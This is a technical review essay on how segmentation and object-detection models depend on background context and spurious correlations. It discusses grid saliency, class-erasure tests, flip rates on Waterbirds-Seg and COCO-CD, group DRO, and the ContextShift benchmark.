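With real photographs, nobody knows in advance which dependences a model has learned, so it is hard to check whether a test finds the right ones. In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) therefore planted a dependence in a dataset they made of small grey images of handwritten digits, with one texture behind the top half of the digit and another behind the bottom half. In the strongly biased version, a certain texture appeared if and only if a certain digit did. In the weakly biased version, the texture always appeared with that digit but also appeared behind other digits.

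The first test confirmed that the networks had learned the shortcut. On test images with random textures, IoU fell for the biased digit, and it fell further when the bias was strong. The bias also affected other digits. Tying a texture to the nines made segmentation of the fours worse, probably because the two digits look alike.

The next step was to see whether a saliency map, a picture of which parts of an image influenced a prediction, would reveal the texture. Their method, grid saliency, blanks out everything except the object and then looks for the smallest piece of context *M* that restores the model's original confidence:

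minimise over *M*: λ · (size of *M*) + (average confidence still missing inside the object)

The number λ sets how strongly the method penalizes a large *M*. If the object alone is enough, *M* is empty. For the biased digits, more than 90% of the map fell on the half of the background with the planted texture. Three older gradient-based methods scored about 50%, which is what guessing would give.

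Hoyer and colleagues then applied grid saliency to Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. When the model correctly labelled a rider, 22% of the saliency in the surroundings lay on bicycles, compared with 10% when it mistook a rider for a pedestrian. For pedestrians, the share on bicycles was 3% when the label was right and 18% when the model called them riders. These results suggest that the model may use bicycles to tell the two apart. But Cityscapes has no deliberately planted bias to check the maps against, and the method's success on digits with two background textures is only modest evidence that its maps of busy streets are accurate.

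### Erasing a whole class

In *Learning Debiased and Disentangled Representations for Semantic Segmentation*, Chu, Kim and Han (2021) used a cruder test on the same street scenes. They made 19 copies of the Cityscapes validation set, masked out all pixels of a different class in each, and recorded how far the IoU of every other class fell. For each class, they then averaged its scores over the three erasures that lowered them most.

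The ordinary model's score for riders fell from 62.6 to 33.0 and for motorcycles from 60.5 to 37.8, while its score for roads barely changed (98.2 to 97.9). Its mean over all classes fell from 77.0 to 68.9. Chu and colleagues also tested a model trained with their method DropClass, which suppresses the internal features of one random class at each training step. That model's mean fell from 78.0 to 70.9, a drop about one point smaller. Even this comparison favours DropClass, because they picked the three worst erasures for the ordinary model and reused them for the DropClass model, whose own three worst may have been different.

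The larger problem is that classes cover very different areas. Road makes up 36.9% of the pixels in the training images and motorcycles 0.1%, so erasing "road" badly damages most images, while erasing "motorcycle" hardly changes them. Road and sidewalk were two of the three classes whose removal most affected "person". This may be because people stand on roads and sidewalks, but blanking out a third of the image might hurt the segmentation of "person" whatever was there. Shetty and colleagues did not remove such surfaces, and neither did *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), on the grounds that removing a sky or a wall has a disproportionate effect.

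### What else the edit changes

A model may react to the traces left by erasing an object. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking any small part of an image could make convolutional networks output the wrong class, apparently because they responded to the pattern of the mask. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026), which is about searching for images of a given object, found a similar problem with objects shown on a blank background. When a search failed, the network's internal description of the object had become most similar to pictures of plain backgrounds. Both findings are reasons to avoid the blank holes that Chu and colleagues used and, to a lesser degree, the constant colour that Hoyer and colleagues used.

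Realistic filling helps but does not guarantee a clean removal. *OmniEraser* (2025) notes that inpainting tools easily leave artefacts in the shape of the erased object or paint in something new. They can also remove too little. According to *BeyondMasks* (2026), shadows, reflections and dust trails often extend far outside the mask. If a car's shadow stays on the road, the model may still use it as a cue, and the test will then understate the model's dependence on the car. Artefacts mostly make the test overstate it, so the net error could go in either direction.

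The natural control is to erase an equal area elsewhere in the image. If removing cars affected the sidewalk in 22% of images, and equally large car-shaped fills elsewhere affected it in 5%, then most of the effect would come from losing the car. Shetty and colleagues tried a similar control. They flipped the car's mask left to right and inpainted there, which kept the hole's shape, size and vertical position the same. The segmentation hardly changed in the examples they pictured, but they gave no rate over the whole dataset. The control also fails for a car in the middle of the frame, because the mirrored mask overlaps the car.

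They also argued that artefacts would have disturbed every class, not just a few. This argument is weaker than it looks because cars usually stand on or beside roads, so a bad fill where a car was removed would disturb the segmentation of roads in particular.

Recent work has better controls, though mostly for models that answer questions about images. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs each erased lesion with two control edits. One has the same shape and is made with the same tool at a random site, and the other is in a ring around the lesion. The paper repeats the test with held-out inpainting tools, and two physicians who do not know which images were edited check whether the signs of disease are gone. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used an image editor to reproduce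 500 pictures without removing anything. Real removals shifted the model's answers by about 0.06 more than these reproductions did, on a scale from 0 to 1, so re-rendering alone does not explain the effect. Similar controls would make Shetty and colleagues' car result much firmer.

No control of this kind accounts for the fact that removing an object can remove legitimate evidence for another object's label. As Chu and colleagues acknowledge, a rider in Cityscapes is a person on a vehicle. With the bicycle gone, "person" is arguably the right answer, but the test counts it as an error. Removing the plant from a pot raises the same problem. One remedy is to show people the edited image and count an error only where they still give the original label. Most people would presumably still tell road from sidewalk without a car, so that pair remains the most convincing of the early results.

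A fall in IoU also doesn't show what kind of error the model made. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) cite both Shetty and Hoyer in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* as evidence that context influences segmentation, but note that neither isolated cases where the model outlines the object correctly and mislabels it.

### Co-occurrence when the labels give no locations

UperNet still came to depend on cars even though it was trained on full outlines, which mark exactly where each car ends and the road begins. The problem is worse in weakly supervised segmentation, where a model must learn to outline objects from labels that list only what an image contains. The usual method trains a classifier, computes a heat map of the regions that support each class (a class activation map), and uses these maps as substitute outlines to train a segmenter. If every picture labelled "train" also shows tracks,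 the classifier can't learn from the labels which of the two is the train.

A better algorithm cannot always fix this. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) gives the example of ducks, whose feet are often hidden, while water is nearly always visible. If water is stronger evidence for "duck" than feet are, any method that marks pixels by strength of evidence will mark the water before the feet. The remedy is different data, such as images of ducks with visible feet and of water without ducks. Group DRO had the same limitation on Waterbirds once the mismatched images were removed.

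In *Separate and Conquer*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2024) measured these errors with a "confusion ratio", the number of pixels wrongly assigned to a class divided by the number correctly assigned to it. For boats in PASCAL VOC, one earlier method scored 1.11, so it marked more false boat pixels than true ones. Their own method, which cuts images into patches to separate objects that appear together, scored 0.32. The ratio does not show where the false pixels lie, so the evidence that they fall on water comes from example pictures.

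*DiCLIP* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, has the broadest comparison. It splits the VOC validation images into those with one labelled class and those with two or more, and tests eight methods on each set. The paper reports that all the competing methods got significantly worse on the second set, but in its table the ratio, averaged over classes, rises by only 0.01 to 0.04. (One method's average is printed as 0.20, which would be a fall, but its class scores average 0.26.) The rise is larger for horses, which often appear with riders. Every method got worse on them, with ratios going from between 0.02 and 0.06 to between 0.10 and 0.26.

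The results for trains show why the averages move so little. Trains and tracks are one of the best-known cases of co-occurrence, but VOC has no label for tracks, so the split counts a train on its tracks as a single-class image, which is supposed to be easier. On those images, the five methods that do not use CLIP scored between 0.48 and 0.62 for trains, and the three that do scored between 0.07 and 0.13. Training on captions may have taught CLIP to tell trains from tracks, but it still associates the two. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP often answers "locomotive" or "bullet train" for pictures of unrelated objects on railway tracks.

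Street scenes remain very hard for this approach. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) trained a leading image-label method on Cityscapes, where the same classes repeatedly appear together. That method reached a mean IoU of 5.8% and labelled road as "bus". The paper's own method, which uses a few labelled points per image, reached 61.7% with the same segmentation network. The methods differ in other ways too, but even one labelled point helps locate the road, whereas a "road" label on nearly every image gives almost no information about which pixels are road.

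## Correct outline, wrong class: Waterbirds and COCO adapted to segmentation

A segmentation model that scores badly on a bird against an unfamiliar background may have missed part of the bird, or it may have outlined the whole bird but labelled it as the wrong kind. Achara and colleagues built two datasets to tell these errors apart, one from Waterbirds and one from COCO. They call a pixel a label flip if the model correctly treats it as foreground but assigns it to the wrong foreground class.

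### Two datasets with a planted correlation

Waterbirds-Seg keeps the design of the original benchmark, but the model must label every pixel as background, landbird or waterbird. COCO-CD contains ordinary photographs of cats and dogs with COCO's outlines, and the spurious cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors.

Each dataset comes with two training sets. In one, the correlation ρ is 0.5, so each animal appears equally often in both settings and the setting doesn't help predict the class. In the other, ρ is 0.95, so 95% of the images show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, or cats indoors and dogs outdoors. The table gives the number of images in each group.

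| Group | Training, ρ = 0.5 | Training, ρ = 0.95 | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-Seg, each of the two aligned groups | 615 | 1,167 | 74 | 642 |
| Waterbirds-Seg, each of the two conflicting groups | 615 | 62 | 74 | 642 |
| COCO-CD, each of the two aligned groups | 417 | 792 | 50 | 125 |
| COCO-CD, each of the two conflicting groups | 417 | 42 | 50 | 125 |

For a given dataset, the training sets are almost exactly the same size, and both models are tested on the same balanced test set. If the model trained at 0.95 does worse, the reason can't be fewer training images or a harder test set.

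COCO has no labels for indoor and outdoor scenes, so Achara and colleagues derived them from COCO-Stuff, an extension of COCO that also labels surfaces such as grass and walls. They sorted its categories into an indoor list and an outdoor list and added up the pixels in each. A photograph counts as indoor if categories from the two lists together cover enough of the image and the indoor pixels outnumber the outdoor ones by a fixed ratio. The rule for outdoor scenes is the same with the lists swapped. A living room with a little sky in the window would count as indoor, while a porch with equal amounts of floorboard and lawn would be excluded. The dataset also excludes any photograph in which the animal covers less than 1% of the frame.

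To check the rule, they looked through 200 validation images, 50 from each group. Two were too ambiguous to label, and the automatic label was right for 196 of the other 198. Agreement is high partly because the rule had already discarded unclear scenes.

Waterbirds-Seg isolates the effect of the background better than COCO-CD does. Its birds are cut-outs, and each training set has about 1,230 of each kind, so raising the correlation changes only the backgrounds. In COCO-CD, an outdoor cat may also be farther away, in different light or jumping. Cutting the outdoor cats from 417 to 42 leaves fewer training examples of all these conditions, so a model could do worse on outdoor cats even if it doesn't use the background as a cue.

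### Separating flips from misses

The flip rate is a share of the pixels that truly belong to an animal:

Flip = (true foreground pixels given the wrong foreground class) / (all true foreground pixels)

The remaining foreground pixels are either correct or missed, meaning that the model labelled them as background. The three shares add up to 1.

Suppose a test image contains a landbird of 10,000 pixels. Two models each label 6,000 of them as landbird, but the first labels the other 4,000 as waterbird and the second labels them as background. If neither model labels anything outside the bird as foreground, the landbird IoU is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6, for both. Achara and colleagues also compute a class-blind foreground IoU, which merges landbird and waterbird into a single "bird" class. It is 1.0 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. The first model has a flip rate of 0.4 and misses no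 bird pixels, while the second has a flip rate of 0 and misses 4,000.

Mean IoU penalizes a flip more than a miss, because a flip lowers the IoU of both bird classes and a miss lowers only one. If the test set also contains a waterbird of 10,000 pixels that both models label perfectly, the first model's 4,000 false waterbird pixels lower its waterbird IoU to 10,000/14,000, or 0.71. Its mean IoU is then 0.66, against 0.80 for the second model. But a reader who sees only the 0.66 can't tell which kind of error caused it.

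Neither the flip rate nor the miss rate measures false alarms. If a model labelled the whole lake as waterbird, as well as the waterbird on it, it would have no flips or misses, and only the IoU scores would reflect the error. The flip rate also doesn't measure how the wrong pixels are spread. A rate of 0.1 could mean that the model mislabels one bird in ten completely or a tenth of every bird. Achara and colleagues show examples of both patterns, with whole dogs indoors labelled as cats and single birds labelled partly as landbird and partly as waterbird. Giving each region its most common label would correct the patchy birds but not the dogs labelled as cats.

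### What the stronger correlation changed

Achara and colleagues trained U-Net, a standard segmentation network, with either a convolutional encoder (ResNet-50) or a transformer encoder (MiT-B2) to extract features from the image. They trained each version in four ways. The first uses cross-entropy, which penalises low probability on each pixel's correct class. The second adds a Dice loss, which rewards overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class. The third is group DRO, with the four combinations of animal and setting as groups. The fourth, background mixing, uses cross-entropy but replaces parts of the background with pieces of other images, leaving the animal unchanged.

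Each cell in the table gives the rate at ρ = 0.5 and then at ρ = 0.95, pooled over all four test groups.

| Encoder and training | Waterbirds-Seg, flipped | Waterbirds-Seg, missed | COCO-CD, flipped | COCO-CD, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 0.057 → 0.126 | 0.026 → 0.040 | 0.084 → 0.116 | 0.110 → 0.109 |
| ResNet-50, with Dice loss | 0.053 → 0.117 | 0.029 → 0.033 | 0.075 → 0.101 | 0.111 → 0.132 |
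| ResNet-50, group DRO | 0.054 → 0.117 | 0.037 → 0.037 | 0.074 → 0.099 | 0.100 → 0.110 |
| ResNet-50, background mixing | 0.051 → 0.117 | 0.034 → 0.045 | 0.149 → 0.111 | 0.151 → 0.110 |
| MiT-B2, cross-entropy | 0.061 → 0.100 | 0.024 → 0.029 | 0.025 → 0.033 | 0.074 → 0.083 |
| MiT-B2, with Dice loss | 0.036 → 0.100 | 0.022 → 0.031 | 0.053 → 0.045 | 0.070 → 0.086 |
| MiT-B2, group DRO | 0.045 → 0.115 | 0.024 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.053 | 0.079 → 0.083 |
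| MiT-B2, background mixing | 0.039 → 0.100 | 0.026 → 0.027 | 0.030 → 0.077 | 0.087 → 0.085 |

On Waterbirds-Seg, flips rose in all eight settings, by 0.039 to 0.070, while misses never rose by more than 0.014. The models still found the birds about as well as before but more often gave them the wrong class. For ResNet-50 with cross-entropy, flips accounted for more than four fifths of the extra errors.

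Many of the flips are not caused by the planted correlation, however. Even with balanced training, the models flipped between 3.6% and 6.1% of bird pixels. "Landbird" and "waterbird" each cover many species, and about 2,460 images are few for learning them all. A raw flip rate therefore includes both ordinary confusion and shortcut use, and the evidence for a shortcut is the increase in flip rate from the balanced training set to the correlated one.

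COCO-CD gives weaker support. Pooled flips rose in six of the eight settings and fell in two, although the paper describes the increase as consistent across both datasets. One of the two falls probably reflects a failed training run, because ResNet-50 with background mixing labelled only 70% of foreground pixels correctly after balanced training, while the other three methods reached at least 80%. The tables give no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how many of the smaller changes are noise. Misses were at least as common as flips in most settings, so on real photographs losing part of the animal was as big a problem as mislabelling it. The choice of encoder made more difference than any training method. With cross-entropy at the stronger correlation, MiT-B2 flipped 3.3% of the cat and dog pixels and ResNet-50 flipped 11.6%.

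All these models also benefited from a validation set that is balanced even when the training set is not, which an ordinary project would not have. Training stopped early according to the loss on this validation set, so images that contradict the cue helped to select the final model.

### The conflicting groups

A pooled flip rate understates the problem because the shortcut gives the right answer on the half of the test images that are aligned. If the birds in every group cover about the same area, the ResNet-50 model's pooled rate of 0.126 implies a rate of 0.195 in conflicting images if it flips 0.057 of the pixels in aligned images, or 0.252 if it flips none there.

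The pooled flip rate can fall even when flips become more common in the conflicting groups. On COCO-CD, the pooled rate for MiT-B2 with the Dice loss fell from 0.053 to 0.045. The same fall would occur if the rate dropped to 0.010 in the aligned groups, where the shortcut helps, and rose to 0.080 in the conflicting groups.

Achara and colleagues compare the groups by IoU. At ρ = 0.95, each class scored higher in its aligned group than in its conflicting group, for both datasets, both encoders and all four methods. The gaps were much smaller after balanced training. These results are the best evidence that the models used the setting as a shortcut in COCO-CD as well, but they don't show which kind of error caused the gap. A group such as "landbirds on water" contains no waterbirds, so a flipped pixel and a missed one lower its landbird IoU by the same amount. Achara and colleagues report that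 flips increased in the conflicting groups, but their tables of flips and misses cover only the pooled test set. A table of all three shares for each group would show which error was responsible.

### Covering the background or the animal

In the appendix, Achara and colleagues use two masking tests to investigate where the flips come from. They filled only the background with a flat average colour in the first test and only the animal in the second. They then compared how often models trained at 0.95 and at 0.5 made flips.

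As the correlation in training grew stronger, the flip rate rose most when only the background was visible, as expected if the models use the background to predict the class. It also rose somewhat when only the animal was visible, especially on Waterbirds-Seg. The paper concludes that strong correlation in training can make a model's classification of the animal itself less certain, even with no misleading background in view. This is plausible, because a model that can predict the class from the background may learn less about the animal. But the flips could also come from removing a background that the model depends on.

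I am more sceptical of another result, on Waterbirds-Seg, where the models trained at 0.95 still located the filled-in bird with a class-blind IoU of roughly 0.80 or more. The paper concludes from this that context alone can reveal where the bird is.

A simpler explanation is that the network outlines the flat, bird-shaped patch that the fill leaves in a detailed photograph. The silhouette may also reveal the class, because a duck and a sparrow have different shapes. On COCO-CD the models often labelled the filled region as background, and Achara and colleagues put little weight on that half of the test. Filling the hole with realistic scenery would remove the silhouette.

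A further analysis suggests how the background could change the label of a pixel on the bird. At ρ = 0.95, a linear classifier could predict the background from a few components of the encoder's features, averaged over the animal's own pixels. The features at the bird's location therefore contain information about the background, although this doesn't prove that the segmentation model uses it.

### Two classes and one cue

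With two foreground classes, every flip on a conflicting image is to the class typical of the background, and every flip on an aligned image is to the other class. The difference between the two flip rates is therefore a fairly direct measure of the shortcut. This would not hold with COCO's 80 classes, where a model might label a bus as a truck even though a street is equally typical of both. A larger test would have to check whether each wrong label is more typical of the background than the correct one.

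Each image in both datasets also contains only one of the two classes, so a model can choose one label for the whole image and apply it to whatever animal it outlines. Achara and colleagues excluded photographs with both cats and dogs to avoid ambiguous supervision. Those photographs would make a demanding test, because a cat and a dog on the same sofa share a background but need different labels. Real scenes also contain many cues, and the UrbanCars results for classifiers suggest that removing one can increase reliance on another.

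### Whether group DRO helps

Group DRO helps on the original Waterbirds task, but its results in segmentation are mixed. At the stronger correlation, it lowered the pooled flip rate for ResNet-50 compared with cross-entropy, from 0.126 to 0.117 on Waterbirds-Seg and from 0.116 to 0.099 on COCO-CD. For MiT-B2, it raised the rate from 0.100 to 0.115 and from 0.033 to 0.053, respectively. The pooled rate can miss improvement in the worst group, which group DRO aims to help, if the other groups get worse. Achara and colleagues report that group DRO improved worst-group performance, but gaps between aligned and conflicting groups remained.

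Three medical studies tested group DRO on segmentation without a planted cue, using groups of patients who differ in ethnicity, race or stage of disease. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on scans of 4,221 White people and 15 Black people to outline the heart. The median Dice score was 0.896 for White and 0.846 for Black test subjects, a gap of 0.050. Group DRO reduced the gap to 0.028. Sampling the Black subjects' scans more often, so that each training batch had equal numbers from both groups, reduced it to 0.003.

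That comparison is partly confounded because the group DRO model was trained with cross-entropy alone and the others with cross-entropy plus Dice loss. Lee and colleagues left Dice out because group DRO needs a loss that it can average over individual images, and averaging Dice scores across images can give a different result from pooling their pixels. If a model finds 8,100 of the 9,000 pixels in one heart and 100 of the 1,000 pixels in another, with no false positives, the Dice scores are 0.95 and 0.18. Their average is 0.56, but pooling the pixels of both images gives 0.90. The group's loss therefore depends on how the images are grouped for the calculation, which Lee and colleagues write makes training unstable.

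The effects were even smaller on retinal images. *FairSeg* (2023) introduced a dataset of 10,000 eye images and added group DRO to two segmentation models. Every racial group's Dice score changed by less than 0.01. Both models did worst on Black patients when outlining the rim of the optic nerve, and group DRO lowered those scores from 0.776 to 0.775 and from 0.731 to 0.723.

*DuetMoE* (2026) tested group DRO on outlining the region to irradiate in prostate cancer, with patients grouped by tumour stage. Group DRO raised the Dice score for the two stages with the highest scores and lowered it for the two with the lowest, from 0.492 to 0.481 and from 0.570 to 0.546. The lowest-scoring group had only 11 test patients. Group DRO seemed to work better on the *FairSeg* eye images, where Dice for Asian patients, the weakest group on the central cup of the optic nerve, rose from 0.827 to 0.850. But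 *FairSeg* had measured 0.820 for the same combination of network, method and data. *DuetMoE* took its score for the plain network from published results and appears to have trained the group DRO version afresh, so some of the gain may come from differences in training.

Group DRO may get a weaker signal in segmentation because each image's loss averages over all its pixels. If a waterbird on land covers a tenth of the image, a segmenter that labels it a landbird can still get 90% of the pixels right, while a classifier that makes the same mistake gets the whole image wrong. This would shrink the differences between the groups' losses, which group DRO uses to shift weight between groups. None of these papers tested this explanation.

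The other two remedies did little better. Adding the Dice loss lowered flips slightly for ResNet-50 on both datasets but made no difference for MiT-B2 on Waterbirds-Seg. Background mixing also helped ResNet-50 a little, but it more than doubled MiT-B2's flips on COCO-CD, from 0.033 to 0.077. This is surprising because Roder and Schweighofer's classifiers improved greatly when they swapped the whole background during training. Mixing in pieces probably leaves enough of the original scene for the model to keep using the shortcut. Waterbirds-Seg has an exact mask for every training bird, so a full swap would be easy to test there.

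### Flagging likely flips without ground truth

Counting flips requires true outlines, which nobody has for new images. Achara and colleagues therefore propose a "flip-risk" score that uses only the model's own probabilities. For each pixel that the model labels as foreground, they ignore the probability of background and rescale the other two so that they add up to 1. If the rescaled probabilities are *q* and 1 − *q*, the pixel's risk is their entropy:

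*r* = −*q* log *q* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*)

The image's score is the average of *r* over those pixels. Suppose a pixel has probabilities of 0.10 for background, 0.54 for landbird and 0.36 for waterbird. The rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.4, and the risk is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. A pixel on the bird's edge might have 0.49 for background, 0.50 for landbird and 0.01 for waterbird. The model is very unsure whether that pixel is part of the bird, but the risk is only about 0.10, because rescaling leaves out the background probability and gives class values of about 0.98 and 0.02.

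To test the score, they sorted the test images by it, divided them into ten equal groups and measured the flips in each. Flips were close to zero in the low-risk groups and rose sharply in the highest-risk ones. The pattern held for both datasets, both encoders and all four training methods. The earlier *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2024) also supports the general idea. It found that simple entropy picks out most misclassified regions, even when a model trained on one set of street scenes runs on another.

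The score fails when the model is wrong and confident. A model that had learned the shortcut perfectly would label every bird on water as a waterbird with near certainty, so its score would be close to zero on the images it gets wrong. The results show signs of this. After balanced training, almost all flips fell in the highest-risk groups, but at ρ = 0.95 they also appeared in groups with lower scores. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (de Jorge, 2023) notes that networks tend to be overconfident, more so when test images differ from the training data. The score is also no use for an animal that the model misses entirely, because there are no foreground pixels to average.

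Sending the riskiest images to a person could widen the accuracy gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) studied classifiers that decline to answer when unsure. Average accuracy on the remaining images improved, but the gaps between groups often widened, especially where there were spurious correlations, and some groups' accuracy fell. Models that were already about equally accurate across groups did not have this problem. Achara and colleagues pooled the groups when they tested their score, so it is unclear how many of the flips it catches are in conflicting images. Conflicting images make up half of their test set. If they were one in twenty, as in the biased training data, a reviewer checking the riskiest tenth would probably find fewer flips caused by the background and more birds that are hard to identify.

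## Changing the background behind an object: ContextShift

Achara and colleagues could test for a shortcut because they had planted one in the training data of their own models. Anyone testing a finished detector has to change the surroundings of an object in a test image and check whether the detector still finds it. *ContextShift*, a benchmark that Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar released in June 2026, does this with COCO photographs. Its central claim is that when the surroundings change, detectors err mostly by returning no box for the object and seldom by reporting something false.

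### Making the edited images

The benchmark starts from the 4,952 photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set that have at least one labelled object. In some edits, Zlotnikov and colleagues rotate, shrink, enlarge or move a single object within its photograph and fill the hole with an inpainting network. They skip photographs where a rotated, enlarged or moved object would not fit or would overlap another labelled object, so they shrink an object in all 4,952 photographs but move one in only 1,355.

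In the other edits, the objects keep their appearance and the background changes. The new background is either a simple pattern (a plain colour, a smooth gradient or soft, blotchy noise) or a real scene with no detectable objects from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place. To paste an object into a scene, the program trims one pixel from its outline to remove traces of the old background, softens the edge, adjusts the brightness by up to 15% to match the new surroundings, and blurs the object slightly.

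The paper reports a dataset of 131,885 images, including 24,121 copies of unedited originals. That total leaves out the real scenes, because the program pastes objects into them during the test. The main test on real scenes uses 1,079 photographs, each with one labelled object, from 30 classes such as cars, horses and chairs. The program pastes each object onto 30 backgrounds, ranging from very unusual to very typical.

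### Measuring how well an object fits a scene

To rank the backgrounds, Zlotnikov and colleagues use normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often an object and a scene occur together with how often they would by chance. If P(*o*) is the share of images that contain object *o*, P(*s*) the share that show scene *s*, and P(*o*, *s*) the share that do both, then

NPMI(*o*, *s*) = log₂ [P(*o*, *s*) / (P(*o*) · P(*s*))] / (−log₂ P(*o*, *s*))

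Suppose 10% of images contain a boat, 5% contain a harbour, and 2% contain both. If boats and harbours were unrelated, 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of images would contain both. The actual share of 2% is four times that, and log₂ 4 = 2. Dividing by −log₂ 0.02 = 5.64 gives an NPMI of 0.35. A score of 0 means that the two occur together as often as they would by chance, 1 means that neither occurs without the other, and −1 means that they never occur together.

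To estimate the shares, the researchers ran YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, on all of Places365 and recorded which of COCO's 80 classes it found in each kind of place. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to pairs of objects.

One weakness of this scale is that its scores come from Places365, while the tested detectors were trained on COCO. Zlotnikov and colleagues recomputed the scores from each tested detector's detections, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.68 to 0.78. The detectors therefore roughly agree on which objects appear in which places. But a shortcut would come from how often an object and a scene appeared together in COCO, which the correlations don't measure directly.

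### What five detectors missed

The benchmark tests five detectors. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, YOLO26M locates and classifies objects in a single pass, and Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE are transformers. The researchers count only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25 and compare missed objects, false alarms and total predictions with those on the original images.

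They summarise AP with the relative area under the severity curve (rAUC), which shows how much of its original AP50 a detector keeps as an edit gets stronger:

rAUC = (area under the curve of AP50 against severity) / (AP50 on original images × range of severities)

Suppose a detector has an AP50 of 0.60 on the original images, and 0.57, 0.54 and 0.48 when objects move by 10%, 20% and 40% of the image. The area under the AP50 curve from 10% to 40% is 0.555 × 10 + 0.51 × 20 = 15.75. Dividing by 0.60 × 30 = 18, the area if AP50 had stayed at 0.60, gives 0.88. For real scenes, the curve is plotted against NPMI instead of severity (here, the distance moved).

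The table gives averages over the five detectors for the edits that don't use real scenes. The first four rows cover only the edited object, and the last three cover every object in the image.

| Edit | rAUC | Missed objects | False alarms | All predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotated | 0.57 | +93.5% | +6.1% | −30.2% |
| Object shrunk | 0.81 | +106.2% | −17.9% | −18.9% |
| Object enlarged | 1.05 | −8.5% | +4.7% | +4.6% |
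| Object moved | 0.94 | +16.4% | −19.8% | −9.3% |
| Plain colour as background | 0.95 | +13.3% | −41.4% | −15.8% |
| Gradient as background | 0.91 | +19.6% | −36.8% | −17.2% |
| Noise as background | 0.82 | +32.4% | −52.2% | −27.6% |

(The paper's own summary prints the figure for missed objects after a move as −16.4%. The separate results for the five detectors average +16.4%, so the minus sign is a slip.)

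Rotating and shrinking objects reduce detection the most, but they are poor evidence of dependence on context because they change the object too. A shrunken dog has fewer pixels, and a sideways dog is unusual against any background. Detectors also did much worse when Borji turned whole photographs upside down, which keeps each object in the same relation to its surroundings. Moving an object is a better test of dependence on context because it changes neither the object nor the scene. Its effect is much smaller, ranging from almost no change in misses for YOLO26M to 41% more misses for Faster R-CNN.

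The main results are on real scenes. The table gives them first for photographs with one labelled object, then for a second test that used all 4,952 photographs, kept all the objects in each and scored one of them at random.

| Detector | rAUC, one object | Missed | False alarms | All predictions | rAUC, all photographs | Missed, all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90.2% | −60.8% | −44.2% | 0.75 | +27.1% |
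| D-FINE | 0.87 | +151.5% | −33.2% | −31.2% | 0.79 | +57.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227.1% | −41.8% | −34.9% | 0.78 | +71.8% |
| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +183.9% | −53.2% | −42.9% | 0.75 | +51.4% |
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +158.6% | −47.8% | −36.3% | 0.92 | +23.5% |

All five detectors missed more objects, raised fewer false alarms and returned fewer boxes overall. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this pattern "prediction suppression".

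### No box, or a box with low confidence

A detector can miss an object because it gives a good box a confidence below the threshold, or because it produces no usable box at all. Lowering the threshold would recover the object only in the first case, but a count of misses doesn't distinguish between the two.

To separate the two, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked at all boxes with a confidence of at least 0.01. An object has a "candidate" if any of these boxes overlaps it with an IoU of 0.5 or more. They measured how much the share of objects with a candidate changed on the new background. They also measured the change in the highest confidence for objects that had a candidate both before and after the edit.

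On the fifth of pairings with the lowest NPMI, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5%, while confidence fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the lost objects, but a substantial gap remained even with the threshold near zero. The researchers conclude that an unfamiliar scene mainly stops detectors from forming candidates and has little effect on their confidence in the ones they form.

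The practical half of this conclusion is sound, since users can't get most of these objects back by adjusting a setting. The claim about the mechanism is weaker, because "no candidate" really means no box above 0.01. Suppose 80 of 100 objects have a box with a confidence of 0.8, and on a new background 60 of those boxes stay at 0.8 while 20 drop to 0.005. The share of objects with a candidate falls by a quarter, but average confidence does not change, because the calculation leaves out the 20 objects that dropped. The analysis would show a pure failure to form candidates, although the detector had only lost confidence. The researchers found few boxes with middling confidence, which rules out a gradual loss of confidence but not a sudden one.

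The pattern is also less general than the paper suggests. Shrinking an object fits the pattern, since it reduced candidates by 7.7% and confidence by 1.2%. But the two fell by similar amounts on noise backgrounds (8.4% and 6.3%), on gradients (4.7% and 4.1%) and after rotation (1.6% and 1.4%).

### The peak at middling compatibility

Detectors performed best in the middle of the NPMI scale. The share of objects with a candidate fell by 3.6% in the middle fifth of pairings, compared with 22.5% in the lowest fifth and 9.9% in the highest. If detectors simply used the scene as evidence, they should have done best at the top of the scale, where objects are in their usual scenes.

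Zlotnikov and colleagues checked this on unedited photographs, where pasting can't be the cause. A classifier trained on Places365 gave each COCO image a scene label, which produced 36,335 object-scene pairs. They ranked the pairs by NPMI and split them into fifths. All five detectors did best in the middle fifth. Compared with that, AP50 was 23% to 35% lower in the lowest fifth, and misses were 29% to 66% more common. In the highest fifth, AP50 was 6% to 14% lower and misses were 8% to 23% more common.

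They explain the two ends of the scale separately. In an unlikely scene, the surroundings don't help detectors recognize the object. Detectors have learned to associate a very typical scene with a particular arrangement, scale and lighting, which a pasted object doesn't match. The researchers compare this to overfitting.

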